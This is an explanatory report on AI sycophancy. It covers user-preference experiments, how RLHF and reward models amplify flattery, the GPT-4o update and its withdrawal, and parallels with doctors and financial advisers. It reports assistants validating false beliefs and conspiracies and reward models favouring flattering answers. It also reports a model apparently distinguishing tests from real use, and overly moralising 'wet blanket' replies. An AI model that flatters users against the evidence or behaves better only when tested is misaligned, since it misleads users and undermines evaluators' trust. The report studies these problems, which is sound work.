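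To check whether their default version was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the more flattering version. Sycophancy did not clearly rise after 2024. If the slight upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version.

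This comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions and excludes models released since May 2026. Other kinds of ingratiating behaviour have changed more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Models may therefore have become friendlier without becoming more one-sided.

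### Whether the wish for agreement levels off

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that the two studies compared flattery with different things. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted a neutral assistant, but GPT-4o was not neutral by default, so they had it write an ordinary answer and then used a second step to remove any validating language. Their participants therefore chose between plenty of agreement and less than a normal assistant offers, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between a normal amount and more.

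Both results make sense if people want only a certain amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann call that amount a "bliss point" and suggest that existing models may already be close to it.

Some arithmetic shows how this could work. Measure agreement by the share of arguments that support the user, so that a balanced assistant scores 50%, the default 62% and the more flattering version 77%. Suppose that a typical person's ideal is 66%, and that they like an assistant less the further it is from the ideal in either direction. The balanced assistant is then 16 points away, the flattering one 11 and the default 4. This person would choose flattery over balance, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and also the default over flattery, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Any ideal between 63.5% and 69.5% gives the same two choices. (Nobody measured Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants on this scale,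 so the numbers only illustrate the idea.)

Other evidence supports this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people gave lower ratings to an assistant that flattered less than the default, but did not give higher ratings to ones that flattered more. Yu and Rau (2026) tested more levels of flattery in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, along with replies that were critical, neutral, mildly supportive, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". Trust in the AI and belief in its competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels.

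The fall came at about the point where people recognised the flattery. Respondents also rated how much each reply seemed to tell users what they wanted to hear, and these scores rose most between the mildly supportive and the sycophantic replies.

More flattery can also add behaviour that people dislike. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* asked people to rate conversations between a chatbot and someone else, and used the ratings to separate sycophancy into three parts. Readers tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and badly of those that seemed to be currying favour. Their reaction to uncritical agreement was mixed. An instruction to flatter more probably increases all three, so the effects on people's opinion of the chatbot could roughly cancel out.

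The appeal of friendliness also levels off. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and had about 2,000 British adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and the most extreme one less. At first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the reserved ones.

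That decline is hard to reconcile with the three-week study, where flattery remained appealing. But the two studies varied different traits, and an assistant can agree with someone without claiming to have feelings. How much people enjoy an assistant may also be a poor predictor of whether they return to it. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, even as people came to enjoy talking to them less.

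The levelling-off explanation has two gaps. No participant in either choice study chose between a default assistant and a neutral one, so we don't know how many users would miss the flattery that assistants already provide. People also differ in how much flattery they prefer, which a single ideal level doesn't capture. Almost half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose an assistant that did not flatter them, so the ideal for many people may be well below today's default.

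### Personal questions and questions about money

The two studies also covered different subjects. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants talked about their own relationships, habits and careers, while Conlon and Schwardmann's talked about lotteries, taxes and savings. Some of the latter tasks were moral, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, but none called anyone's past behaviour into question. People can learn that they have misjudged a tax bill without feeling that they are a bad partner or friend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may work differently where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

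Yu and Rau's experiment is the best evidence on whether the topic matters, because it used the same five levels of flattery across different topics. At the flattering end of the scale, trust fell more sharply for conflicts at work than for some personal conflicts. The most extreme flattery made the AI seem warmer again only in quarrels within personal relationships.

Claude's default level of sycophancy varies by subject. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. If people want more agreement on those two subjects, Claude already gives them more by default.

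People may also go to AI for different reasons. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could say whether they preferred to use one of their chatbot conversations now or save it for a later task. They were more eager to use one on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less eager on moral tasks. They apparently saw the chatbot mainly as a source of information, and extra encouragement is of little use to someone who wants help with a tax calculation.

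But the subject can't fully explain the levelling-off. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also found it in conversations about political opinions, where there was no payoff and no correct answer. In Yu and Rau's study, trust also fell at the flattering end for personal conflicts, though less steeply. People probably want more agreement on some subjects than on others, but still only up to a point.

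Records of people choosing between two AI answers suggest that some of their apparent preference for flattery is a preference for agreement that is deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of such choices, which companies and researchers use to train models. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

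### Whether the truth will come out

People might also want less flattery when they expect to find out whether the adviser was right, as they often can with a forecast but not with advice about a quarrel.

Neither choice study really tests this. Only 7 of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks paid a bonus for a correct answer. In those 7, participants knew that a mistake could cost them money, but they rated the chatbot right after deciding, before they had seen whether its advice turned out well or badly.

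*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes an experiment that would directly test whether people prefer AI advisers that flatter them to ones that tell the truth. The researchers registered the plan in May 2026. In it, 800 US adults each answer multiple-choice questions and see an AI's answer to 30 of them. The experiment randomly varies whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant.

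Suppose the correct answer to a question is B and a participant has chosen C. The AI can agree with them by answering C, correct them by answering B, or disagree but still be wrong by answering D. C and D are equally useless, so if people rate C higher than D once they know the correct answer, they must like agreement for its own sake. If they rate C higher than B, they like agreement more than being corrected.

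The participants score each answer from zero to five stars and have an incentive to give high scores to the kinds of answer they would want from an assistant. Half of them learn the correct answer before scoring and half learn it afterwards, so the researchers can see how much of C's appeal remains when participants know the correct answer.

The plan also handles the other explanations well. Half of the participants get questions on mathematics and English usage, and half get questions about American social and political groups, where people may be more attached to their answers. The AI agrees with 45% of some participants' wrong answers and 25% of others', but its accuracy is almost the same for both groups. The AI's explanations come from a common set of templates, so correct answers aren't systematically better written than wrong ones. At the end, the researchers ask participants what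 they would pay for an AI that fits their ratings.

Caprini and colleagues say the smallest effect in a pilot was 0.62 standard deviations, which is large, but they do not give its direction. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published results from the full experiment.

A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would help to separate agreement from tone. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* says the researchers, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, where the AI moves its answer towards what the user believes, from "verbal" sycophancy, which consists of praise and reassurance. Suppose someone thinks their house is worth $400,000 and the evidence points to $340,000. An AI that answers $380,000 in a flat tone is numerically sycophantic. One that answers $340,000 and praises the owner's grasp of the market tells the truth about the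 value but is verbally sycophantic.

The researchers plan to vary the two separately and measure how much people rely on the answers and how good their decisions are. They will also ask how confident people were beforehand and whether they noticed the flattery. Raux compares choosing an AI to choosing friends, and the team expects the best level of flattery to differ from person to person. A nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement that an experienced manager would find irritating. The experiments are under way, and the team has not yet reported findings.

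## How user approval shapes the models companies release

In the experiments, researchers set how much an assistant flattered people, and people reacted to it. Outside the laboratory, people's reactions also shape the assistant. Companies record which answers users like and train later models on those records, so even a slight preference for agreement can make those models regularly agree with users.

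### From a person's choice to a model's behaviour

Companies collect preference data by showing a person two AI answers to the same request, asking which is better, and recording the choice. Some companies pay workers to make these comparisons, and some ask ordinary users.

Training an assistant involves far more answers than people could ever compare. The company therefore trains a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score for how much people would like it. The usual way to train one relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, then:

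P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

The company then uses the scores to change the assistant's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant drafts N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty limits how far the assistant drifts from its earlier behaviour.

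If the scores come only from people's choices, accuracy matters only as far as it affects those choices. Suppose the choices imply that agreeing with the user adds 0.25 to an answer's score, and that an error takes away 0.15:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the user and is correct | +0.25 |
| Agrees with the user but is wrong | +0.10 |
| Disagrees with the user but is correct | 0 |
| Disagrees with the user and is wrong | −0.15 |

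When the user is mistaken, the flattering answer leads the correct one by 0.10, so people choose it 52.5% of the time.

The penalty for errors can be this small even if people care a lot about accuracy. Suppose that anyone who notices an error takes off 0.6, but only one person in four notices. About 41% of the people who notice still choose the flattering answer, compared with 56% of those who don't. The overall share is again 52.5%.

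A company could easily miss the problem in its data. If users are right in 70% of the comparisons, people choose the correct answer 56% of the time overall, so they seem to prefer accurate answers. The preference for the wrong answer appears only in the comparisons where the user is mistaken.

Training can then turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to flatter. Suppose the assistant agrees with mistaken users in 30% of its drafts, and the drafts are otherwise equally good. With best-of-four sampling, a mistaken user sees a correction only if all four drafts disagree with them, so the chance of a flattering answer is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With eight drafts, it is 94%.

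RLHF has a similar effect. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.05, the share of flattering answers also rises from 30% to 76%. In practice, answers differ in clarity, length and much else, which weakens the effect. But the assistant can still end up flattering users most of the time, even if people prefer flattering answers only slightly more than half the time.

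### What people's choices rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bonus of this kind in real preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection made by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a version of the formula above in which each feature raises or lowers an answer's score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

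No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, close to the effect of the 0.25 bonus in the example. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user who states one and asks for comment. Some answers only corrected the user, some also explained the correction, and some flattered the user by arguing convincingly that the user was right. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023, scored the flattering answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the flattering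 answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure exaggerates the problem. The researchers picked each flattering answer from 4,096 drafts with the help of another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. The flattering answers may therefore have scored higher largely because they were fuller and more persuasive.

People did better than that. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each flattering answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception, so they had no pride at stake. Their mistakes show that people can fail to recognise a well-argued falsehood, not that they enjoy being told they are right.

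Optimising answers for the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 drafts, two forms of sycophancy became less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

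### What later studies changed

The 2023 analysis counted any match with the user's beliefs, whether or not the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta study of deserved and undeserved agreement, used HH-RLHF and two other collections, and first judged whether each user's claim was valid. The "lead" in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

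| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead for agreement, all comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Lead when a claim about morals or relationships was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

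The last row is the most revealing because it covers cases where agreement is not deserved. Agreement had its largest lead, 23 points, in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. These voters are also the most like ordinary chatbot users. The lead was much smaller in HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers were only acting as users. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, disagreement did slightly better. The collections also contain different questions, so the way the choices were collected can't explain the whole contrast.

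According to the study, if most users in a dataset are right, people may have good reasons to choose answers that agree with them, but the reward model can still learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right.

Companies now use AI models as well as people to judge answers, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Meta researchers trained a small model using an AI judge that scored answers by values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values rather than playing them down raised the model's rate of undeserved agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

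An assistant can also become more sycophantic after training, when it has information about its user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points. A company might add such a profile to make the assistant more helpful, without meaning to change how often it agrees.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval shaping a released model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,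 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, to the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily.

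The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. According to the investigation, its members thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and they opened an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the measurements looked good. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

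Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The withdrawal did not remove all the flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version partly because it was better at science, mathematics and coding.

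The trial of HH is some of the best evidence of demand for flattery in ordinary use, because it recorded what people did as well as what they said. But HH differed from the other versions in several ways, and people may have returned for its better memory or fresher information. OpenAI has not published the size of the difference in return rates. A short trial also couldn't show whether people would tire of the flattery. The complaints don't settle the question either, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users.

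### Protests over the removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional beliefs. Willison noted that people lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. One user said in a Reddit post that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that its warmth felt "human". The post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, received 10,000 upvotes.

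Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, and by 12 August it was available to all paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. This time OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

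The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. Most ChatGPT users couldn't choose it because they didn't pay, and paying users had to select it from a menu. It had also become less dependable for emotional conversations, because from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). But even ten times that share would be only 1% of users.

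The protests also provide little evidence about flattery itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people missed its creativity, and others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and complained about GPT-5's manner. This user valued something more than intelligence, but that could have been warmth, flattery or both.

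The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners chose to speak up and may differ greatly from other users. Wu collected a larger sample of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and also found a mixture of reasons. People wrote about what they had gained from long use of GPT-4o, whether the replacement was good enough, and whether OpenAI had treated them fairly. But this sample also consists of protesters, so it cannot show what the people who quietly switched to GPT-5 thought.

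The protests show that some people valued GPT-4o strongly and were upset to lose it. They are not evidence that most users wanted it, or that those who did would have chosen it over an equally warm and familiar model that didn't flatter them. The users who mocked the April update and those who protested the loss of GPT-4o in August may have been different people.

Even so, OpenAI says the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm and choose styles such as "friendly". A small group can therefore affect what everyone else uses if its members care more than most and speak up.

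### How users rate conversations that weaken their judgement

Ratings from everyday use of Claude are less exposed to this problem, though people still choose whether to give them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values. In some of these, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged.

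Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases of any kind, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by validating what they already thought, and less often by making things up.

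To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and the patterns were consistent across subjects.

Users gave lower ratings when they realised that something had gone wrong. Ratings were much lower than average in conversations with signs that users had sent a message or made a judgement that didn't reflect their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But when the signs showed only that a user had adopted a false belief, ratings were above average, presumably because the user still thought the belief was true. This fits the idea that many people reward flattery because they mistake it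 for good advice.

It is less clear that the validation itself caused the higher ratings. A user may give a thumbs-up to a conversation about a painful breakup because they felt grateful for any help, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply. Ordinary flattery also counted as only a "mild" risk in this study, so the comparison provides little evidence about everyday compliments.

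The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests designed to tempt the assistant into taking over a user's judgement, then selected answers with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely raised or lowered the proportion of harmful answers, so the reward model's preferences did not simply match the users' ratings. A company can therefore weaken the link between approval and training, but a neutral reward model won't remove a problem the assistant already has.

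### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic has since used its study of personal guidance to create training data on relationship guidance, which it used to reduce sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Opus 4.7 was also less sycophantic on other subjects, which suggests that a company does not need to correct flattery one topic at a time.

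How much this means depends on the test. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the classifier in that study, which judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic both chose them and trained the models. Other companies use different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable.

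Reducing flattery may make a model too negative. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Users may have good reason to dislike such responses. A company that measures only flattery could mistake a more discouraging assistant for a more honest one.

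Sonnet 5 also appears largely able to tell tests from real use, although Anthropic says this has only modestly affected its behaviour so far. If an assistant behaves better when it detects a test, the reported improvement would overstate the real one. Conversations from real use are a useful check on this.

### When the flattering assistant wins customers

Companies also have to consider what their competitors offer. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all OpenAI employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he said the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and one of the company's goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits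 are a reasonable measure of usefulness only if people can tell when an assistant has helped them.

In the earlier example, a user who gets 70 of 100 questions right can consult either a flatterer or an independent adviser. The independent adviser gives 15 more correct answers but contradicts the user 36 times. If each extra correct answer is worth $10 to the user and each contradiction is as unpleasant as losing $2, the independent adviser is worth $150 − $72, or $78, more than the flatterer.

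Users can credit the adviser only for the benefits they discover. If this customer learns the correct answer to one question in three, they will notice about $50 of the benefit but feel all $72 of the annoyance. They will switch to the flatterer and be worse off. The independent adviser keeps this customer only if the customer learns the correct answer to at least 48% of the questions.

This threshold depends heavily on what the assistant is used for. A programmer usually finds out quickly whether code works, so a flattering assistant that approves faulty code soon looks unreliable, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. *Who's in Charge?* reports that software development accounted for about 40% of Claude conversations, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to care about accuracy.

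Professional users also have more to lose from mistakes. If a correct answer is worth $100 instead of $10, the independent adviser wins as long as the user checks about one answer in twenty. A business can also test several assistants on questions with known answers before it pays for any of them.

However, an assistant that is accurate at work may not be frank about personal matters. The same assistant could be excellent at helping a programmer but sycophantic when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, and the programmer's employer would have no reason to complain.

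Reputation can help people who can't check answers themselves. If one user exposes a flattering answer in public, others can learn from it without making the same mistake. In April 2025, for example, public ridicule helped to end the HH update within days. But it was easy to see that a soggy cereal café was a bad idea. Reputation protects people much less when an assistant leaves out the other side of a quarrel, because an outsider who reads the answer doesn't know what is missing.

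Users may also be slow to leave. Both Wu and Lai draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining). Someone who has spent months learning to work with one assistant would lose some of the benefit by switching, so they may complain instead. This gives a company some room to make its assistant franker without losing users at once, but it also protects a company whose assistant flatters too much.

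People seem to gain little from more flattery than assistants already provide, and the comparison of 54 models showed no clear rise in flattery after 2024. Competition may therefore do less to push companies towards extreme flattery than to discourage them from going far below today's level. This differs from the common reading of the competition argument, which predicts ever more flattery.

Letting users choose a style, as OpenAI does, is one possible solution, since a single company can then serve both people who want a "candid" assistant and people who want a "friendly" one. It works only if the friendly style changes the assistant's manner and not its judgement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* notes that training for warmth can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Someone who asks for a kinder tone might therefore also get worse advice, and the company could not tell from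 a thumbs-up whether they liked the tone or the advice.

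## Doctors, financial advisers and other human professionals

People took agreeable advice from one another long before chatbots existed, so their liking for it may have little to do with machines. In the quarrel experiment that labelled AI-written replies as human or AI, flattery had about the same effect on people's views under either label. But most people in the AI experiments had little to lose from bad advice. Patients and investors can lose their health or their savings, so they might care more about the truth.

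### Patients' hopes and their ratings of doctors

Chemotherapy does not cure lung or colorectal cancer that has spread to other organs, but it can extend patients' lives, usually by weeks or months. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 1,193 US patients who had chosen chemotherapy for these cancers. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked them how likely they thought the treatment was to cure them. The correct answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients gave a more hopeful answer, said they didn't know or declined to answer.

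The patients also rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave enough information, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. The patients who gave the highest ratings were the most likely to be mistaken:

| Rating of doctors' communication, out of 100 | Mistaken about a cure, lung cancer | Mistaken about a cure, colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
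| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the odds of being mistaken were 1.9 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one. If 61% of one group is mistaken, odds 1.9 times as high correspond to about 75%, so the figure does not mean that the top group was nearly twice as likely to be mistaken.

The mistake can change what patients choose. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but not to live substantially longer without being cured.

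Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors who are more optimistic about chemotherapy as better communicators. However, the researchers did not record what the doctors said. A hopeful patient might forget a clear explanation and also rate everyone generously. Even most of the patients who gave the lowest ratings were mistaken about chemotherapy, so patients' preference for optimistic doctors can explain only part of the problem.

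Doctors can also leave patients with false hope without telling them anything false. Earlier studies found that oncologists usually tell patients when a disease is incurable. But in one study that observed cancer care closely, doctors and patients moved quickly from the bad news to the treatment schedule, and the planning made both more optimistic than the facts justified.

More recent research shows the same pattern. For *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, researchers in Spain surveyed 986 patients between 2020 and 2023. About 74% had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them, and patients who expected to live longer and better were more satisfied with their oncologists.

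### Hopeful and blunt doctors on video

An experiment can show whether the message itself changes the rating. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each, in random order. In both, an actor playing a doctor spoke to a woman who had already had several courses of chemotherapy and was too weak to benefit from more. One doctor told her that no further treatment was available. The other spoke vaguely about treatments that might be possible if she grew stronger. Each doctor made five empathetic statements and used the same body language, and the two actors swapped roles for half the patients.

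The patients rated the hopeful doctor as more compassionate. On a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the median score was 15 for the hopeful doctor and 23 for the blunt one. After the hopeful message, 63 patients considered the doctor trustworthy, compared with 39 after the blunt one. When asked to choose, 57 preferred the hopeful doctor, 22 preferred the blunt one and 21 had no preference. Before the videos, the patients had shown no statistically significant preference for optimistic over realistic messages.

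This looks like the gap between stated and rated preferences in the AI studies. But the hopeful doctor did not lie outright, and 43 of the 100 patients did not choose that doctor. Patients also tended to prefer whichever doctor they saw second, perhaps because bad news is easier to accept the second time. The order was random, so this effect did not favour either message, but it suggests that the preference is not very firm.

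A doctor can also sound hopeful without being less accurate. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024) showed two videos to 220 parents whose very premature babies had survived. In both, a doctor explained that a baby with bleeding in the brain had a 50% chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50% chance of impairment. One video presented these figures as chances of survival and healthy development, and the other as risks of death and disability.

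Parents preferred the hopeful version by 196 to 24. Those who saw it first rated the doctor's compassion at 34 on a scale from 5 to 50, compared with 15 among those who saw the other version first. They also felt better informed, and their odds of remembering the survival figure correctly were four times as high. These parents may have been especially drawn to hope because their own children had lived, and the doctor's manner matched the wording in each video. Still, the result shows that people can strongly prefer a hopeful adviser when both advisers give the same facts. Some of the preference in the cancer experiment may likewise have been for a kinder way of putting things.

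Hopeful wording isn't completely neutral, however. Parents who first saw the hopeful version thought the baby's prospects were better, although the odds were identical.

### After the bad news

A hopeful doctor may lose some of this advantage when treatment goes badly. In a later randomised trial, *The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome on Patients' Perception of Physician Compassion*, patients read that the treatment had ended badly. Their ratings of both doctors' compassion did not change, but they became less likely to choose the more optimistic doctor for themselves or their families. They also rated both doctors, including the franker one, as less professional than before.

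Ratings from real consultations suggest that patients penalize doctors only slightly for bad news. *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception* (Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 186 cancer patients at a Swedish hospital. The 31 patients who had received bad news, such as a relapse, gave their doctor's empathy a median score of 44 out of 50, compared with 48 from the others. The two groups had received different news, so the comparison measures the effect of delivering bad news, which is not quite the same as the effect of being frank about it.

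*Impact of Prognostic Discussions on the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Fenton, Duberstein and colleagues, 2018) measured frankness more directly. The researchers recorded visits between 265 people with advanced cancer and their 38 oncologists, then scored how much each patient and doctor discussed the patient's prospects and the shift from fighting the disease to relieving symptoms. The average score was only 4 out of 45.

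More discussion did not damage the relationship. Three months later, patients whose visits had included much more discussion (two standard deviations more) felt slightly closer to their doctor (by about 0.24 standard deviations). Their confidence in getting information and attention from doctors did not change. However, doctors may speak more openly to patients they already get on with. The score also measures only the amount of discussion, not how gloomy it was.

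These results may be compatible with the video experiments, because the viewers judged two strangers after a few minutes, while the patients in Fenton and colleagues' study had months to find out whether the information was useful. People may give a frank adviser a slightly lower score at first without wanting a different adviser later.

### Financial advisers and mistaken clients

Investors want to make money, so they have a clear reason to value an adviser who corrects their mistakes. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar tested whether advisers do this by sending them trained people who posed as clients with different investments.

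The study took place in the Boston area. Mullainathan and colleagues' 2010 draft explains that the clients claimed to have either about $50,000 or about $100,000 in retirement savings. Some had 30% of their money in one industry that had done well the previous year and wanted to find more recent winners. Others had 30% in their own employer's shares, which is risky because they could lose their job and their savings together. A third group already had a sensible mix of bonds and index funds, which cheaply track a whole market. (A fourth group held only cash deposits.)

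Most of the advisers earned commission, so they stood to gain when clients moved into funds with higher fees. They responded like this:

| What the client held | What would have served the client | What would have paid the adviser | What advisers tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's winning industry | Spreading the money more widely | Encouraging repeated trades | Support the client's strategy |
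| Employer's shares | Selling most of them | Selling them and buying funds | Neither encourage nor discourage it |
| Index funds and bonds | Leaving them alone | Switching to funds with higher fees | Recommend a switch |

Advisers suggested funds run by professional stock-pickers in nearly half of the visits, and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%.

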